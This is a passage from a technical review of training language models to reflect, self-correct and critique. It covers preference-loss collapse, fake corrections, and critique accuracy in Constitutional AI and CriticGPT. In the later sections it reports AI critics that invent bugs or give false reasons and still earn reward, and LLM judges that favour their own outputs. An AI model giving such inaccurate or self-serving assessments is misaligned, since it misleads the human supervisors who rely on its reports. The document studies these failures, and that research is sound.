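In the most extreme failure, the model ranks texts almost perfectly but writes the same fragment over and over. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, first produced this failure in Llama-2-7B with data on driving decisions. Each training example ranked four responses by the severity of their consequences. After 504 steps, the model put the best response first in 99.5% of new lists, but almost every text it wrote degenerated into repetitions of "textt".

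The training loss was a variant of DPO that compared average log-probabilities per token, had no reference model, and used a small β. Under this loss, 14 of 17 base models collapsed within six times the original training length. Most collapsed onto one token, and two collapsed onto forms of one word, such as "crash".

Li and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift in the model's final hidden states, which they call the common-mode offset. Training added nearly the same vector at every position, for every prompt, and for both chosen and rejected texts. The output layer turns hidden states into a score for each token, so a fixed shift raises the scores of the same tokens everywhere. In four collapsing runs, the offset alone lowered the log-probabilities of both kinds of text by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the margin between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. Because the loss is based on this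 margin, the offset has little effect on it.

The shift becomes destructive when it raises one token above the one the model would otherwise have chosen. The researchers define the dose as the offset's boost to that token divided by the gap it has to overcome. In 510 training snapshots, no token took over most positions while the median dose was below 1.

Two experiments tested whether the offset caused the collapse. Adding the offset to an untrained copy of the base model made it produce the repeated token on every test prompt, while random vectors of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the offset's effect from the collapsed model cut degenerate outputs from 100% to zero. The model wrote normal text again but still failed to use the required answer format.

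### Which losses push too far

A preference loss has less effect on the model as the margin grows, and Li and colleagues treat that effect as practically zero at a scaled margin of 5. For losses on per-token averages, this is a gap of 5/β nats per token, plus a little for SimPO's target margin. Ordinary DPO sums the margin over the whole text, so the gap is 5/(β × number of tokens) nats per token. The table shows runs that trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback pairs. The win rate is how often a separate reward model preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's.

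| Loss | Relative training length | Stopping gap (nats per token) | Dose | Degenerate answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1 | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 1 | 42 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 1 | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 3 | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
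| DPO, β = 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

Ordinary DPO did not degrade even with three times the training, because its loss stopped driving changes to the model much sooner than the per-token loss did. The reference model does not explain the difference, since adding a reference model to the per-token loss made no difference to the result. SimPO did not collapse, but it still damaged the model, whose answers became strings of unrelated words that a test for repetition missed. When training started from SimPO's own fine-tuned checkpoint with the published settings, the shorter run won 63% of comparisons with that checkpoint, but the longer one won only 34%.

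This gives a rough guide for reflection training. With ordinary DPO at β = 0.1, the stopping gap is 0.2 nats per token for a 250-token reflection, well within the healthy range, and 2.5 for a 20-token critique, about the same as SimPO's. With normalised DPO, the gap depends only on β. It is 1 with the setting in *Limite 1B* and 10 with Yuan's β of 0.5. Normalising for length while keeping β at 0.1 would raise the gap to 50, above the value at which Llama-2 collapsed.

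The same study casts doubt on ranking accuracy as a measure of progress. Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, models that ranked new pairs more accurately tended to write worse answers, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between ranking accuracy and win rate.

### Preventing the collapse

The fix in *ECHO* has two parts. The first subtracts the average shift from the hidden states of the rejected texts when calculating the loss, so that a larger shift no longer appears to improve the ranking. The second penalises the shift according to its size, how strongly it raises any one token, or both. On the driving data, *ECHO* also keeps a likelihood term like that of Pang and colleagues.

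With the fix, none of the four base models tested collapsed, even though three were trained for three times the original length. At most about 12% of their outputs were degenerate, and the models still ordered 94% to 96% of new pairs correctly. When the likelihood term alone, DPO-Positive or the regularised normalised loss was used without the fix, a single rare token ended up with 71% to 81% of the probability that training had moved on rejected texts. All three methods work to keep the probabilities of particular texts from falling, but none directly limits the shared shift.

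With the likelihood term alone, only 2% of sampled outputs were degenerate at that point. In such cases the collapse can start only after the answer ends, where the term has no effect, so a check of the visible answers may miss it.

At six times the original length, the fix failed for an OLMo-2 model, which cycled through related words. On UltraFeedback, the fixed model won 65% of comparisons with the base model, no better than ordinary DPO's 66% to 68%, so the fix offers little benefit at DPO's usual settings. It matters more for losses that rank several reflections at once or average over tokens with a small β. For those losses, the offset can also give early warning. In seven of the nine models that Li and colleagues followed closely, the token that later took over was already among the eight that the offset raised most, in one case 1,200 steps before it took over.

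## When trained reflection does not improve the answer

A model can write long, fluent reflections while its answers stay the same or get worse. This can happen even when training went smoothly and the model often notices its errors.

### Four failures

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs*, the paper that introduced Self-Fix Step-DPO, gives an example of two of these failures. In a soccer drill, each of 11 players must pass the ball three times to each of the other ten, which makes 11 × 10 × 3 = 330 passes. A model trained with S²R halved this to 165, then *confirmed a wrong answer* when it rechecked its work. A model trained with LEMMA also began with 165, then recalculated and got 330, but it *spoiled a right answer* by going back to 165 because 330 was inconsistent with its earlier result.

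A third failure is a *fake correction*, in which the model announces a fix but keeps the error, as in the custodian example. The fourth is *needless reflection*, in which the model doubts or rechecks correct reasoning and reaches the same conclusion.

Repair and damage rates do not distinguish all four kinds of failure. Spoiled answers raise the damage rate, but confirmed errors and fake corrections both count as unrepaired answers, so telling them apart requires reading the reflection. Needless reflection affects neither rate and is visible only as extra text.

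### Correcting more often but scoring lower

The researchers who compared Self-Fix Step-DPO with LEMMA and S²R on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also measured how many errors each model caught. Error recall is the share of wrong steps that the model flags with a phrase such as "Wait", and the table gives percentages. The researchers describe both older methods as supervised fine-tuning, but their overview lists S²R as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

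| Method | Training | MATH | GSM8K | Self-correction rate | Error recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 50.4 | 86.2 | 37.0 | – |
| LEMMA | SFT | 48.5 | 83.3 | 45.3 | 49.9 |
| S²R | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 48.7 | 84.4 | 46.5 | 54.6 |
| Step-DPO | Preference pairs | 51.8 | 86.4 | – | – |
| Self-Fix Step-DPO | Preference pairs | 51.0 | 86.7 | 28.8 | 33.2 |
| Self-Fix with GPT-4o's explanations | Preference pairs | 51.7 | 87.1 | 23.9 | 35.9 |

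The researchers conclude that their models correct themselves more selectively, while the older methods teach models to follow a correction template whether or not there is an error.

This conclusion depends on what the self-correction rate means. The paper's metrics section defines it as the share of correct solutions among those in which the model corrects itself. By that definition, the older methods' corrections succeed about 46% of the time and the Self-Fix models' 24% to 29%, which would count against the Self-Fix models. In the discussion of results, the rate instead means how often a model corrects itself. This is probably the intended meaning, because the argument makes sense only that way. However, 37% would then be surprisingly high for an untrained Llama model, since Kim and colleagues rarely found successful self-corrections in other standard models, although they did not count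 failed ones.

Even if the rate is a frequency, the table is weak evidence of selectivity. A selective model flags wrong steps much more often than right ones, but error recall covers only the wrong steps, and the comparison includes no false-alarm rate. Self-Fix Step-DPO's self-correction rate is 38% lower than S²R's, and its error recall is 39% lower. A model that flagged everything less often would show much the same pattern. The version with GPT-4o's explanations looks more selective, because its rate is 49% lower than S²R's and its recall only 34% lower. This comparison is rough, since the rate is measured over solutions and recall over steps.

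Another, simpler explanation for the scores is that LEMMA and S²R may have made the model worse at solving problems on the first attempt. Both scored below the untrained model, while plain Step-DPO, which includes no training on corrections, did about as well as either Self-Fix version. Measuring accuracy before any correction, along with false alarms on correct steps, would help to decide between the two explanations.

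### What reflection adds in reasoning models

The studies below measured what reflection contributes in reasoning models that learned to reflect through online reinforcement learning, or by imitating the output of models trained that way. None of the studies trained a model on preference pairs, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of DPO.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) analysed eight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics problems. Four were trained by reinforcement learning and four by distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions. Kang and colleagues used a language model to mark every line of the output that stated an answer to the problem, and human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of its marks. They call the text between one such answer and the next a reflection.

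More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of each model's tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

These figures make reflection look less useful than it is, because a model that is usually right has few errors to repair. In another experiment, the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found an answer in its reasoning. The last column below, calculated from the two accuracies, shows the net share of errors that further reasoning removed. AIME and AMC are US mathematics competitions.

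| Test | Accuracy when stopped at first answer | Accuracy with full reasoning | Tokens saved by stopping | Errors removed by continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 29% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 23% | 17% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 37% | 30% |
| MATH500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 49% | 54% |
| OlympiadBench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 28% | 14% |

On MATH500, the easiest set, continuing past the first answer used about as many tokens as reaching it, but removed more than half of the errors. Kang and colleagues found that models reflect more on easy problems and consider this a poor match to difficulty. Yet reflection removed the largest share of errors on easy problems here, perhaps because those errors were easier to notice. If the detector mistook an intermediate result for the first answer, that may also explain some of the accuracy lost by stopping there.

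Kang and colleagues found that training improved models' first answers much more than it improved their gains from reflection. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on solutions cut off after one to six answers, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Models trained on solutions with six answers scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on solutions with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points and reflection for 0.3. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models, raising first-answer accuracy by 4.6 and 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.3 and 0.1.

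They also varied the share of training solutions that contained a real correction, from none to all, over about 6,000 problems. The chance that a wrong answer was followed by a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen, with no upward trend. Imitating successful corrections therefore did not make the models better at correcting.

### Checks that repeat the reasoning

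The kind of reflection may matter more than the amount. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning, mostly by DeepSeek-R1, into 17 categories. They adjusted a language model's prompt to bring its labels into line with those of experts, then used the model to label most of the steps. Most reflections only checked earlier work. The models rarely explained why an attempt had failed or changed their approach as a result.

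In one of the rare exceptions, the model had calculated an area of 81 for a whole triangle, but the problem gave an area of 288 for part of it. The model traced this contradiction to coordinates it had taken from the code for a drawing, which used a different scale, and started again.

DeepSeek-R1's checks after giving an answer corrected only five wrong answers, all for formatting errors. QwQ, another reasoning model, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Chen, Wu and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct itself. They cut off the reasoning after the wrong answer and prompted the model to explain the cause of the error, consider alternatives and change its strategy. This fixed 43 of the 62 cases.

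The result shows that the models could solve many of these problems, but the experiment started only from answers known to be wrong, so it could not measure how often correct answers would become wrong. It also had no plain retry for comparison. When the researchers repeated their main analysis on a newer model, MiniMax-M2, its checks were more effective, so the weakness may be less severe in more recent systems.

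In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) use the term *superficial reflection* for rechecking that leads to no meaningful revision. They measure the share of reflection words, such as "wait", that appear in correct responses. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered 55.6% of AIME 2024 problems correctly, but those responses contained only 26% of its reflection words. Its wrong responses therefore averaged about 3.6 times as many reflection words as its correct ones. This does not show that reflection caused the errors, since hard problems lead to both more reflection and more mistakes.

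### Do later solutions do more harm than good?

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors") that a reasoning model's first solution is usually its best and that later ones can do harm. They compared first and later solutions from five models on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Excluding cases where both solutions were right, the later one replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 13% to 21% of cases and a wrong answer with a right one in 1% to 7%.

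Jiang and colleagues treat the shares of cases in which reflection spoiled or repaired an answer as the probabilities of each outcome, but they calculate both shares over a mix of right and wrong first solutions. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, reflection repaired a wrong answer in 5.4% of cases and left it wrong in 79.1%, so it repaired 5.4/84.5, or about 6%, of the wrong answers. The rate at which it spoiled right answers can't be calculated from these figures, because they omit the right answers that stayed right.

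Their finding also conflicts with that of Kang and colleagues, who tested the same model on the same competition and found that stopping at the first answer *lowered* accuracy by 5.8 points. One possible explanation is that a later solution can count as spoiled even if the model's final answer is right. Kang and colleagues' comparison is more useful for judging accuracy because it covers the answers the model would actually give.

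The strongest evidence in *FoE* comes from an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts telling Qwen3-8B that it had made an error early in its reasoning. During the first solution, the model truly corrected the error 67.1% of the time. In another 32.4% of cases it made a fake correction, changing the wording while its later reasoning still relied on the error. During later solutions, fake corrections rose to 64.2% and refusals to 31.1%, leaving about 5% for true corrections. An early error therefore becomes much harder to remove after the model has built a solution on it, even when a prompt points out the error.

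### When reflection should help, in theory

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) presents a theory in which any advantage of repeated attempts with reflection over independent attempts depends mainly on whether the model can find the *earliest* wrong step.

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, each step has one right and one wrong option, and the model chooses between them at random. An independent attempt succeeds about once in a million. If the model identifies its first wrong step after each failure and never takes it again, it fails at most 20 times, because there are only 20 places to leave the correct path. If it could identify only the last step of each failed attempt, each failure would rule out only one of about a million complete solutions.

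Real reflection is less reliable, so the theory makes weaker assumptions. After the same early error has appeared in at least m failed attempts, the model identifies it with probability p or higher. Each time it flags a step, that step's log-odds fall by η. The number of attempts needed is then, apart from smaller logarithmic factors, at most on the order of

nWm + (nW / pη) · log(1/γ) + (1/p²) · log(1/δ)

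Here n is the number of steps, W is the number of options at each step, γ is the lowest probability that the untrained model assigns to a correct next step, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The total grows with the product of n and W, while the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with n. The probability p can be quite low, since halving it only doubles the second term and quadruples the third.

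A model that finds errors late can need far more attempts to solve a problem. If it flags errors only in the second half of a 20-step solution until it has eliminated them all, its chance of taking the right first step does not improve during the first 1,023 attempts. More generally, the number of attempts can grow exponentially with the distance between the first error and the step the model flags. Occasional false alarms do less damage, because the bound on attempts grows only in proportion to the number of times the model wrongly flags each correct step.

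Wolf and colleagues also work out how strongly a model should react to an unreliable reflection. If a reflection flags the first wrong step with probability p and otherwise flags the last right one, the best value of η is log[p/(1 − p)]. A reflection that is right 90% of the time should cut the odds of the flagged step by a factor of 9, and one that is right 60% of the time by a factor of 1.5. One that is right half the time should not change the odds.

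### How far the theory carries over

The theory assumes that every reflection follows a failed attempt and that the search stops as soon as the model finds a correct solution. This amounts to assuming an oracle verifier, so the theory covers reflection that fixes a wrong answer but not reflection that makes a correct answer wrong. It also assumes that the model never resumes from a step it has already rejected. Wolf and colleagues found that real models often return to rejected steps and loop, which accounted for many of the models' failures.

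Their experiments give the theory some support. When they planted one error in arithmetic or equation-solving steps, Qwen3-4B-Instruct often identified the first wrong step, although it sometimes flagged a later one. They also restarted a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems from many points to estimate the chance of success at each. Most self-corrections barely changed that chance, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot.

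Evidence from *FoE* also supports this. New errors appeared more slowly when Jiang and colleagues corrected an error that had caused later ones. When they corrected only the later errors, the original error kept producing more.

Locating an error is not enough to fix it. In Li's tests, described earlier, all three models became worse at correcting an error when given hints about its location. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that the model always gives the right next step some probability. In practice, training may need both a preference pair that rewards finding the first error and one that rewards the right replacement. The first stage of Self-Fix Step-DPO provides the second kind.

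### How reliable doubt has to be

Training a model to doubt less, in order to curb needless reflection, can backfire. Kim and colleagues studied corrections that reasoning models began without any visible error. On average, only 24% of these corrections concerned reasoning that was wrong, according to GPT-5.

Such unreliable doubts can still be worthwhile. Suppose a share s of them fall on wrong reasoning, and that acting on a doubt repairs wrong reasoning with probability r and spoils right reasoning with probability d. Doubting raises accuracy if

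s · r > (1 − s) · d

At s = 24%, r must be about 3.1 times d. A model that rechecks a correct step and then carries on has a very low d, so it can raise many false alarms without lowering accuracy. Needless reflection lowers accuracy only when it often introduces errors.

To test the effect of removing expressions of doubt, Kim and colleagues told each model to reason without expressing uncertainty, collected 800 of its correct solutions, and fine-tuned it on them. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 50.0% to 30.0%. They compared each model only with itself before fine-tuning, so some of the loss may come from the fine-tuning rather than the lack of expressed uncertainty. The test had only 30 problems, but the 32B model's fall from 24 correct answers to 13 is large.

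### Training a model to leave right answers alone

A better aim is to help the model decide more accurately whether to revise by training it on both right and wrong first answers, as SRPO does. Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to reasoning models, using SFT followed by online reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs.

In the first stage, self-critique fine-tuning (SCFT), the model critiques its own solutions and then trains on the critiques that reach the correct result, whether by correcting a wrong solution or confirming a right one. The second stage, RLERR, uses the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct and on a score from 0 to 10 that a strong language model, such as GPT-4o, gives the reflection. A reflection that calls a right step wrong, or approves a wrong one, scores at most 2, however thorough it looks.

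To test critiques separately, Wang and colleagues gave each model the answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had produced for the 30 AIME 2024 problems. Seven were right and 23 were wrong. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages, and the last column shows how well each critic did when solving the problems from scratch.

| Critic | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after critique | Critic's own accuracy |
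|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1 of 23 | 2 of 7 | 20.0% | 55.6% |
| With SCFT | 4 of 23 | 1 of 7 | 33.3% | 60.2% |
| With SCFT and RLERR | 9 of 23 | 1 of 7 | 50.0% | 63.1% |
| With critiques written by DeepSeek-R1 | 6 of 23 | 1 of 7 | 40.0% | 60.2% |

Training clearly made the critics better at repairing wrong answers. Wang and colleagues also conclude that it taught the models to avoid changing right answers, but that claim rests on a difference of one problem. All four critics did worse when shown another model's answer than when they solved the problems themselves. The untrained critic could solve more than half of the problems, yet it repaired only one answer. Seeing a finished solution seems to have hurt its performance, and training reduced this effect without removing it.

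The mix of training critiques had little visible effect on average accuracy. Training on 1,000 critiques that corrected wrong answers gave 60.8%. Adding 500 critiques that confirmed right answers raised this to 61.7%, while adding 1,000 gave 60.7% and adding 3,000 gave 60.2%. These differences are too small to establish a best ratio, and the comparison does not measure how often revision made right answers wrong.

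The reward for good reflections seems to work best alongside a reward for correct answers. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with either reward alone brought its AIME 2024 accuracy to about 42–44%, while using both brought it to nearly 49%. Wang and colleagues warn that their models may still become too cautious and try to correct valid steps.

### Stopping instead of retraining

Developers can also limit needless reflection without changing the model's weights. Kang and colleagues trained a second small model to predict from the question alone whether reflection was likely to help. If the prediction was positive, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third answer, and otherwise it stopped at the first. This method used 24.5% fewer tokens and lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. Always stopping at the first answer lowered it by 3.8 points.

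RED, the method in *FoE*, requires more evidence before ending the reasoning. It regularly interrupts the model, uses four different prompts to get an answer, and stops only when the same answer is the most common for all four prompts and frequent enough for each. It also steers the model away from likely errors during the first solution. On AIME 2025, RED halved Qwen3-8B's token use and raised accuracy from 61.1% to 63.3%. That gain is only two more correct answers in 90 attempts and may come from the steering, but RED avoided the loss of accuracy that Kang and colleagues found when they stopped at the first answer.

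### Balancing acceptance and resistance

Avoiding unwarranted revision matters most when someone challenges the answer. In Abbasloo and Cheng's tests, Qwen3-8B had a success rate of 53% when the challenger was wrong and 84% when the challenger was right. Training it only to resist challenges would raise the first rate but would probably lower the second.

Preference pairs could cover both valid and mistaken challenges to a first answer. In half of the contexts, the first answer would be right and the challenge wrong, and the chosen text would keep the answer and explain the flaw in the challenge. In the other half, the challenge would be right, and the chosen text would accept it and correct the answer. Chosen and rejected texts would need similar openings and lengths, so that the model could not learn to tell them apart by surface features, as it can with fixed signal phrases.

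An evaluation would have to report both figures before and after training, because equal scores don't show that the model has improved. Suppose training moved the model from 53% and 84% to 70% and 70%. If each case is a simple choice between keeping and switching, d′, the measure of discrimination used earlier for PASS and FAIL verdicts, would barely change, going from about 1.07 to 1.05. The model would have become more likely to keep its answer, but no better at telling good challenges from bad ones.

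## Whether preferred critiques are true

A person who uses a critique to check a model's answer needs the critique to be true. If it describes a fault that does not exist, the person may reject a good answer, even though a model given the same critique might revise well. Neither outcome labels nor judge labels guarantee that a critique is true.

### Accuracy, usefulness and faithfulness

A critique is *accurate* if its claims about the attempt are true. It is *useful* if it leads to better revisions. Critique utility and outcome labels are meant to measure usefulness. A reflection is *faithful* if it describes what actually led the model to its answer.

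In the pencil problem, the reflection "I lost a ten in the multiplication" is accurate because the product was ten too small, and useful because it directs the revision to the right step. But the model may have copied 74 from a faulty worked example in its prompt, in which case the reflection would not be faithful. Researchers can test for this by removing the example. If the answer changes and the reflection never mentioned the example, the reflection left out something that affected the answer.

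### Inaccurate critiques in Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels of harm. In the first stage, a helpful model answered requests designed to provoke harmful replies. It then critiqued its answer against one of 16 written principles and revised it, four times per request. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and ordinary helpful answers, but not on the critiques.

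In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and another language model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which then scored answers during reinforcement learning. Neither stage trains the model to write critiques, since it learns from revised answers in the first and from comparisons between answers in the second.

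A false critique can precede an acceptable answer, as in one published sequence that starts with a request for ways to steal from a grocery store. By the second revision, the answer described stealing as unethical and illegal and suggested food banks. The third critique was nevertheless that the answer should point out that theft is illegal. The next revision was still good, and slightly firmer. The fourth critique was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although the request had not mentioned children.

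Bai and colleagues found that critiques from their 52-billion-parameter model were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Critiques improved the revisions of smaller models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. Their results weaken that argument, because a reader cannot assume that a critique explains the revision if the critique is often wrong and the model revises about as well without it.

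In the second stage, the judging model's choices became almost certain when it wrote out its reasoning first. The researchers limited the preferences recorded as labels to between 40% and 60%, because the assistant otherwise learned to give more extreme answers.

### A small replication and its collapse

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the Constitutional AI method with Llama 3-8B but replaced the reinforcement learning with DPO. The model critiqued and revised its own answers, and Zhang fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of the resulting conversations. The fine-tuned model then answered each harmful request twice, and GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer. Zhang used about 5,000 of these pairs for DPO training. As in the original method, the pairs consisted of answers, not critiques.

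The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. Helpfulness on MT-Bench, a two-turn conversation test, fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of the loss was in the second turn, where the score fell by one point.

The final model also sometimes repeated polite closing sentences over and over. Zhang traced this to the first stage, in which many revisions contained strings of repeated emojis. The principles concerned harm, so a revision could pass the critique despite this defect. The vocabulary collapse in *ECHO*, by contrast, came from the preference loss.

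Zhang concludes that small models may struggle to improve themselves and that this ability may emerge only in larger models. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because Zhang tested one model and did no run with the emojis removed. The more practical lesson is to clean the revisions before training on them.

### How much the content of a critique matters

A revision may be better than the first attempt simply because the model tries again. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, separated this effect from the critique's effect. They had Qwen3-8B revise the same first attempts at writing tasks using different kinds of feedback. The first attempts scored 72.33 on WritingBench.

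| Feedback | Gain after revision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Generic critique | 1.01 |
| Trained critic's critique of a different text | 0.55 |
| Trained critic's critique of this text | 2.78 |

About a third of the gain with the matching critique also appeared with no critique. Scores rose slightly even after a critique of the wrong text, though most of that critique's claims would have been false. But the content of the matching critique did matter, since scores with it were 1.8 points higher than in the best of the other conditions.

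The researchers trained this critic with a score based on whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the reviser follows it, and whether the weakness improves. The gain was 2.11 when a critic was rewarded only for better revisions and 1.90 when one was rewarded only for good-looking critiques. In a separate comparison, a judge rated critiques from larger untrained critics more highly, but the revisions hardly improved. Larger revisers did better with the same critiques. Because the judge was a language model and the tasks were open-ended, these results are weaker evidence of whether the critiques are true than a test with known errors would be.

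### Right answers after wrong verdicts

Mathematics allows a stricter test, because a program can check whether the critic judged the first answer correctly. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics with online reinforcement learning. They found that a critic rewarded only for the result of the revision got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, but worse at judging the other kind. Their method first rewards correct judgments, then adds a reward for correct revisions.

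The table compares critics based on Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote the first answers and the revisions. Retroformer and CTRL are earlier methods that reward critics for the results of revision. TheoremQA contains university-level questions in mathematics, science and finance. All figures are percentages. The first row gives the accuracy of the first answers, and a critic that approved every answer would get the same score for its verdicts.

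| Critic | MATH-500 final accuracy | MATH-500 correct verdicts | TheoremQA final accuracy | TheoremQA correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every answer | 84.6 | 84.6 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| SFT | 85.6 | 83.4 | 29.8 | 24.4 |
| Retroformer | 85.8 | 84.8 | 29.4 | 22.4 |
| CTRL | 85.8 | 84.8 | 29.0 | 21.3 |
| Critique-RL | 86.6 | 93.0 | 30.4 | 51.1 |

On both tests, the two outcome-trained critics judged answers about as accurately as a critic that approved everything. Answer accuracy on TheoremQA still rose by more than 7 points after their critiques, but some of that gain may come from having a second attempt, since the comparison doesn't include a retry without a critique. Critique-RL gave more than twice as many correct verdicts on TheoremQA as these critics did, but final accuracy was only about one point higher. Its verdicts were correct 51% of the time, while rejecting every answer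 would have been correct 78% of the time, so verdict accuracy alone can mislead when most answers are wrong.

Xi and colleagues also tested SuperCorrect, which uses DPO to train a student model to prefer a teacher's critiques to its own. With Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, its final accuracy was 72.8%, slightly above that of a fine-tuned version of Self-Refine after one round (71.4%). But only 62% of its verdicts were correct, compared with 76% for Self-Refine and 87% for Critique-RL. Xi and colleagues suggest that the student's critiques of easy problems were often as good as the teacher's, so many labels were wrong. They used their own version of SuperCorrect and a small model, but the result is direct evidence that DPO on critiques can produce good final answers and poor judgements.

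False critiques may be rare among those that lead to a correct revision. Xi and colleagues collected 600 of their critic's critiques, each of which had turned a wrong answer into a right one. GPT-4o, which had the reference solutions, judged the critique's verdict correct in 96.2% of cases and rated 93.3% of the critiques as high quality. About 40 critiques therefore led to a right answer without being rated high quality. Every first answer in the sample was wrong, so these figures don't measure how often the critic invents faults in correct answers.

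A critique can give false reasons for a correct verdict, and *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that such critiques often earn the same reward as sound ones. Adding a reward based on how many of several revisions were correct improved both solving and critiquing.

### CriticGPT and invented bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early attempt by OpenAI to train critics for human supervisors. The researchers trained a GPT-4 model to critique code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described them, then compared several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train the critic with reinforcement learning.

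On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. But CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. The contractors had instructions to favour accurate critiques, so even careful readers may prefer a critique with more false claims if it also catches more real problems.

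Longer critiques tended to report more real bugs and more invented ones. Suppose each comment has a 20% chance of identifying the serious bug and a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others. Two comments would catch the bug 36% of the time and include a false claim 19% of the time. Five comments would raise these figures to 67% and 41%. CriticGPT's developers could adjust this balance after training by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest total of its reward score and an adjustable bonus for each passage it commented on. They did not know which balance would produce the best training labels.

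CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, reviewers agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. The other 76% included both false reports and true but minor ones. A second contractor working without critiques gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The critiques could also have misled some reviewers. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented problems.

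People can filter out some false claims. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it produced critiques about as thorough as CriticGPT's, with fewer invented bugs. Other contractors preferred these to critiques by people working alone in 60% of comparisons. In another experiment, though, critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the code.

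Contractors often disagreed about which critique was better overall, but agreed more when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests. A person or model choosing between critiques is therefore more likely to prefer the accurate one if they already know what is wrong with the work.

### Do models favour their own critiques?

CriticGPT's contractors rated their own critiques more highly than independent raters did. Language models may have a similar bias. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites findings that models rate both their own writing and their own judgements above those of other models. The finding about judgements is more relevant here, because a judgement of an answer is close to a critique.

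Later work questions how much of this is bias. A model may choose its own answer because the answer is right, or because the model is unsure and its votes are erratic. For questions the judge got wrong, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes replacing the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer and measuring how often the judge votes for the replacement. Only votes for the judge's own answer beyond that rate count as self-preference. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), only about half of the reported cases survive a test based on the judge's own voting pattern. That paper found no detectable preference for a model's own text in the data it analysed. It also cites a study of 20 judges comparing texts of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own text and nine favoured the other.

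Newer results still show the bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human raters and with six unrelated judges. Most judges showed an extra preference for answers from their own model or its family. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) helps explain the mixed evidence. The bias is clearest when models score free-form text, but it was weak or absent when four models revised their own text to meet requirements that a program could check.

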